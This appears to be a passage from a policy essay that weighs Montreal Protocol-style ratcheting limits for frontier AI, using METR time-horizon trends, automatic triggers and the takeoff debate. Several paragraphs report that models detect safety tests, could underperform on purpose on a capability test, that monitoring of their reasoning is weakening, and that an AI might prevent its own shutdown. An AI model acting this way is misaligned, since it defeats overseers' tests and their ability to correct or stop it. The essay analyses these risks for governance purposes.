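The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The ozone parties closed a similar loophole in 1990 by adding ten little-used CFCs to the treaty. Adding reinforcement learning to a perplexity limit would be harder,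 because perplexity does not measure it.

Kaplan would therefore keep loss as a measure alongside a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders cannot otherwise test models that a company uses only internally. These measures could support a separate proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

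Kaplan's evidence against relying on loss alone is convincing, and Pachocki had already partly accepted this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". But several measures are harder to turn into a rule than one. If a model passes its monitoring tests but exceeds the capability limit, somebody has to decide which result counts. Neither company has named anyone to do that, and each would prefer measures on which its own models look safe.

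### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues raise another difficulty, which would affect almost any limit on AI. A company that may not train a stronger model can still discover how to train one. If the limit is later lifted or the company breaks it, the accumulated discoveries could bring capabilities most of the way to where they would have been without the limit. Rivals could also steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to limit research into better pretraining methods as well as the training itself.

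The ozone limits led companies to do research that made the next cut cheaper. A perplexity limit would have the opposite effect, because an AI company waiting at the limit would be learning how to go beyond it, which would make the limit harder to keep. Safety research could offset this if the limit gave companies a strong enough reason to do it, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to tie each step to safeguards.

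Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable outside body judges compliance. They expect a delay to be worthwhile even if companies later make up for some of it, and they hope a flawed first standard would give people something to amend. Supporters of the ozone treaty could have said the same about the 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987, but they also had a procedure for amending it.

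The table sets the AI arrangements beside the ozone treaty.

| Arrangement | Standing assessment | Power to change limits without a new law or treaty | Limits that bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, and adjustments must rest on it | Yes, for chemicals already listed | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, yearly | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, yearly with updates | No | No |
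| EU AI Act | Yes, including alerts about single models | Yes, by delegated act | Binding duties, but no limit on capability |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly review of definitions | No, the legislature must act | Binding duties, but no limit on capability |
| Framework convention (proposed) | Possible | Only if a protocol includes it | Only through protocols |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft (proposed) | Yes, a technical body | Yes, by the technical body | Yes, on training computation |
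| OpenAI's evolving limits (proposed) | No body named | Limits meant to evolve, but no procedure | Voluntary, with no first limit set |

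## Could such a procedure keep pace with AI capabilities?

The ozone treaty's members normally need at least a year to change a limit. That was acceptable for gases whose concentrations rose by several per cent a year, but AI capabilities are rising much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, reports that the *time horizons* of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

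### How far AI could advance while governments decide

If time horizons double every *d* months, then over *T* months they grow by this factor:

growth = 2^(T/d)

At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow tenfold in the 12 months that an ozone adjustment normally needs for notice and entry into force. They would grow about 570-fold in the 33 months between the Montreal and London conferences, and about 10,000-fold in a four-year assessment cycle. By comparison, a gas concentration that grows by 5 per cent a year increases by 14 per cent in 33 months.

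These results depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives longer doubling times for earlier periods, and the table compares these with the latest one.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 33 months | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (measured since 2019) | 4-fold | 35-fold | 175-fold |
| 131 days (measured since 2023) | 7-fold | 200-fold | 2,300-fold |
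| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10-fold | 570-fold | 10,000-fold |

These figures extend a past trend and are not forecasts. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and the best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. Ten thousand times that is well over a century of full-time work, so nobody could test such a result. Even horizons of several months are hard to interpret, as METR (2026) points out, because its tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length involve other people. The 12-month figure is easier to picture, since ten times 27 hours is 270 hours, or a little over a month and a half of full-time work.

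### What a longer time horizon does and does not mean

METR times skilled people on each task, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing an 8-hour task, 80 per cent for a 2-hour task and 20 per cent for a 32-hour task.

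Time horizon does not measure danger. A model with a short horizon could be dangerous if it gave good advice on making a weapon, while one with a long horizon could be harmless if it did what people intended and nobody misused it. The tasks are also narrow. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Earlier models had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required them to see and use a computer screen.

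Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, though the horizons of particular models could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains, because METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

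It is less clear that AI is improving as quickly at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

That gap, a factor of 33, is about five doublings, or roughly 18 months. If it stayed constant, rule-makers would have that much more time, but AI performance on real work would improve as fast as performance on the tests. However, Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, a yearly procedure would have a better chance of keeping up than the table suggests.

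### Shorter cycles

The simplest remedy is to decide faster. If governments want AI time horizons to no more than double between a proposal and its entry into force, the whole process can take no more than 3.6 months. This is legally possible, but even under the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90-day procedure for changing its lists, a change applies only about six months after the 90 days end.

Governments would need more time than model testers because they have to consult at home. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, although it cannot cover every release. Nearly 200 governments could hardly consult at home three times a year, so they would probably have to give the decision to a small council. That would make the objection about consent more serious than it is for ozone.

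More frequent meetings also would not resolve disagreement, which caused most of the ozone treaty's long delays. A council that worked by consensus could meet every few months instead of every year and still fail to agree.

On the current trend, governments that keep a 12-month procedure would need to propose a rule when models had reached about a tenth of the level at which it should apply. For a rule meant for models that can do a month of work, or 167 hours, governments should have made the proposal when models could do about 17 hours. Models can already do 27 hours, and at this rate they would reach 167 around September 2027. A rule proposed in December 2026 would take effect about three months too late.

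### Limits scheduled in advance

The ozone parties avoided some of this problem by agreeing on several cuts at once, each with its own date. AI rules could do the same, for example by requiring stronger protection against model theft in 2027 and outside approval of new training runs in 2028. Companies would know what to prepare for, and governments would not have to negotiate each step separately.

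Such a schedule needs a reasonably good forecast, and forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen some reasonable arguments that time horizons could reach 8 hours by about August 2025. METR estimated 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jumps.

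In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought the forecast was already much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours looks close to the original forecast, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the two numbers are not on the same scale. A legal schedule written in hours would have had the same problem.

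The ozone schedule could work despite bad forecasts because it limited the tonnes of CFCs directly. If demand for refrigerators grew faster than expected, the permitted amount stayed the same. An AI schedule would work this way only if it limited capability or computation directly. If it only set dates for new safety duties, faster progress would mean that more capable models arrived before those duties took effect.

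### Automatic triggers

A third approach ties the rule to a measurement instead of a date. Governments would agree in advance that when a model passes a certain test, stricter requirements take effect without another vote. This could remove most of the delay, because governments would finish the difficult negotiation before anyone needed the rule.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing that research. In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of the company, thinks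 Anthropic has already crossed it.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the measurement is imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. A rule with a threshold of two would have taken effect if it required any part of the range to reach two, but not if it required the whole range to be above two. An automatic trigger therefore has to specify how to treat uncertainty, which means choosing who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

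The cautious version has the further advantage of giving some companies a reason to offer testers better access, because a company that believed its model was safely below the line would want testers to narrow the range. Electronics firms lent their engineers to the ozone panel for a similar reason.

Triggers can fail in other ways. A company could train a model to do badly on the test that matters, or delay the test. The second condition in Anthropic's policy also requires a judgement about what caused the acceleration, which no test can provide. And a trigger covers only the abilities its drafters thought of. The 1987 ozone treaty left out methyl chloroform, but governments could add it three years later because the next meeting was already planned. A system of triggers would still need regular meetings to correct such omissions.

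### What outsiders can measure

Any country with the right instruments can measure CFCs in its air without asking the manufacturer, which is how scientists discovered illegal CFC-11 emissions. Outside scientists need a company's cooperation to test its unreleased AI models.

Anthropic gave METR data on training and computation, test scores for internal models, and interviews with staff, but could remove confidential information from the published version of METR's study. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a legitimate concern, including for safety, but the removal leaves other experts unable to check METR's reasoning. By contrast, when researchers published the CFC-11 measurements,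 other groups could compare them with their own.

According to Mowshowitz, adding private data on recent internal models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. With public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that capabilities had jumped once and otherwise improved at their old rate. A treaty could give inspectors confidential access, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

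Tests also go out of date. METR's January 2026 test set had 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31. By May, METR was warning that any result above 16 hours was unreliable.

New tasks can change the results for old models too. When METR updated its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. If a law had applied to models with horizons above three hours, GPT-5 would have been exempt under the old test and covered under the new one, without any change to the model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have revised ozone-depleting potentials in a similar way, but they decide when to do so, and the chemicals do not advance beyond what existing instruments can measure.

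Automatic scoring works best for problems with a clear answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test models on other kinds of problems. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The results are encouraging for anyone worried about AI taking over research, but experts had to judge the designs. That takes longer than automatic scoring, and a company could dispute the marks.

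A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as people intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

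This makes good behaviour in such a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave with real users, although it does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The same problem could affect an automatic trigger, since a model that held back on a capability test would keep the stricter rules from applying.

Regulators could rely less on tests if they could watch models in use. Companies often use one AI system to check another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If AISI is right, governments that want a limit based on monitoring, as OpenAI proposes, would need to define it soon, while monitors can still provide evidence about it.

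### Do the favourable conditions carry over?

Companies could replace CFCs because people wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and other chemicals or methods could provide those. The chlorine that CFCs put in the stratosphere was not part of what people wanted. With AI, the ability that customers pay for is often the one that creates the risk. A model that can find and fix weaknesses in software can also help an attacker. Some partial substitutes exist, such as a medical model that cannot help with hacking. But a safe system with the same general abilities as a dangerous one would depend on better safety methods, and there is no list of promising methods comparable to the 14 candidate substitutes for CFCs.

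Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, fewer than made ozone-depleting chemicals, which should make negotiation and inspection easier. But DuPont earned little of its revenue from CFCs, while advanced models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A model is also much easier to copy than a chemical plant, so the number of companies able to train one does not limit how many people can run it once its files are public.

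These companies do have some interest in stricter rules. A developer with good safeguards could gain if the law required every developer to have them, which may be one reason for OpenAI's call for shared limits. But DuPont's position was better because it could sell a new product when the old one became illegal. A cap on AI capability would mostly protect a company from its competitors. Other companies could reasonably suspect that the leaders wanted a rule to preserve their lead.

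Members of an agreement could put some pressure on other countries by refusing to sell them specialised chips. These chips are the nearest equivalent to a controlled chemical, since large training runs need many of them and few companies can make the best ones. As with CFCs, trade restrictions would work least well against a country with a large home market and its own factories. They would also become less effective if better methods let companies train strong models on fewer chips.

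The ozone hole was an unusually helpful warning. It was large and easy to show on a map, it appeared over an almost empty continent, and scientists traced it to chlorine within about four years. AI has also produced alarming incidents, including one during AISI's testing, but each has its own immediate cause, which a company can usually fix before carrying on. No single measurement links these incidents to general capability the way chlorine linked CFCs to the hole.

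Some AI harms would be easier to reverse than ozone depletion. CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century, while a company can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes. But the company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a training method that rivals have learned. If an AI system gained enough control to prevent people from switching it off, recovery might be impossible. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could start with a modest cut because, if it proved too small, recovery would take longer but they would still have time to correct the mistake.

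### Gradual progress or a sudden jump?

Whether step-by-step rules can work depends partly on how quickly the most powerful AI systems arrive. Researchers have argued for years about the length of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, expected a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He meant that world output would double over four years before it ever doubled within one year. He argued that when many companies compete to build something valuable, one of them will usually build a slightly worse version first, so powerful AI would enter a world that weaker AI had already changed.

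If this is right, the ozone treaty is a useful model. Weaker systems would cause smaller accidents, and each accident would give governments evidence and a reason to tighten the rules. A standing panel could explain what had happened, and governments could act on its findings at a regular meeting without first negotiating a new treaty. An early rule might also lead companies to develop better safeguards and tests, which would make the next rule cheaper to follow. Governments do not need to predict the final danger before starting, and they could not have predicted it for ozone in 1987.

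But gradual progress in this sense would still be extremely fast. The world economy now takes more than 20 years to double. Four years is one ozone assessment cycle, so governments would get one full review and about four annual meetings before the faster period began. Christiano does not consider gradual progress safe, either. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported. The parties took almost that long to get from the Montreal agreement to the London one.

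Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with Christiano in a published exchange in 2021. He expects that a small improvement could produce a large change in what AI can do. One of his examples is human evolution, since human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, but humans can build rockets. He also doubts there would be much economic warning, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's economic effects small until a system was powerful enough to act without permission.

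On this view, a ratchet that starts with modest limits could still be at its first or second step when the decisive system appears. Earlier accidents might not help, because people could fix what went wrong and conclude that the problem was under control. The first limit would have to be strict enough to prevent the disaster by itself. This reasoning underlies the training ban in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

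Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions on which they differed. Christiano gave about an 8 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, the result is weak evidence for his view of takeoff as a whole.

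METR's results fit parts of both views. Time horizons have mostly followed a smooth curve, as Christiano would expect. But between two versions of Claude Opus released ten or eleven weeks apart, the estimate rose from about 5 hours to about 12. The range for the newer model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR could not tell whether the increase was small or very large. A smooth curve this steep raises many of the same difficulties as a jump for a body that meets once a year.

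### When AI speeds up AI research

The pace of AI progress could also increase. Cotra argues that if progress at Anthropic has doubled mainly because of AI, then AI must be speeding up its researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from additional computation and better methods. If each normally contributes half, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

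Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so faster thinking helps only partly. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of ten, close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff report. If the effect keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

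Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback, is less sure that it will. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he separates it into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and that research produces better AI. The METR study made him much more confident in the first link. He still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the second, and that progress after full automation "could go either way".

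Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast. If this doubled the rate that METR measured in November, time horizons would double every 1.8 months and grow 100-fold during the ozone treaty's 12-month process. If it tripled the rate, they would grow 1,000-fold. A limit on using AI for AI research could therefore help a slow procedure more than any reform of it. Governments would need to agree on the limit before the acceleration went much further and enforce it inside companies, where outsiders can see the least.

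### Does capability have to set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether rules have to follow capability this closely. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

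If they are right, the growth factors in the table matter less. A hospital may take years to change how it works after a better model comes out, and regulators can respond to each use as it spreads. A yearly adjustment could be fast enough for that. The three also urge governments to reform their institutions and strengthen society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better protection for hospitals and power grids is useful whichever model an attacker has, so it does not depend on measuring capability accurately.

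Kapoor and his co-authors' argument is least reassuring about AI companies, which can put a new model to work on their own research as soon as they have trained it. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. Naam's figures give them some support, since the companies' own work seems to lag much further behind test results than the usual charts suggest. METR's study of Anthropic points the other way. Both concern the same few companies, and so much of the evidence is confidential that outsiders cannot yet settle the question.

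### Rivalry between states

Rivalry could stop a procedure from working even if AI advances slowly. A country outside the ozone treaty could save little more than the cost of replacing CFCs, but a country outside an AI agreement might hope to gain a military or economic lead over the members. Trade penalties and money for conversion would have to outweigh that hope, which could be much harder than offsetting the cost of replacing CFCs.

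The same fear makes cheating more dangerous to the agreement. Other countries could wait while scientists traced the illegal CFC-11, because a few extra years of emissions did not give China power over anyone. A government that suspected a rival of a secret training run would have less reason to wait, and it might start its own before inspectors could investigate.
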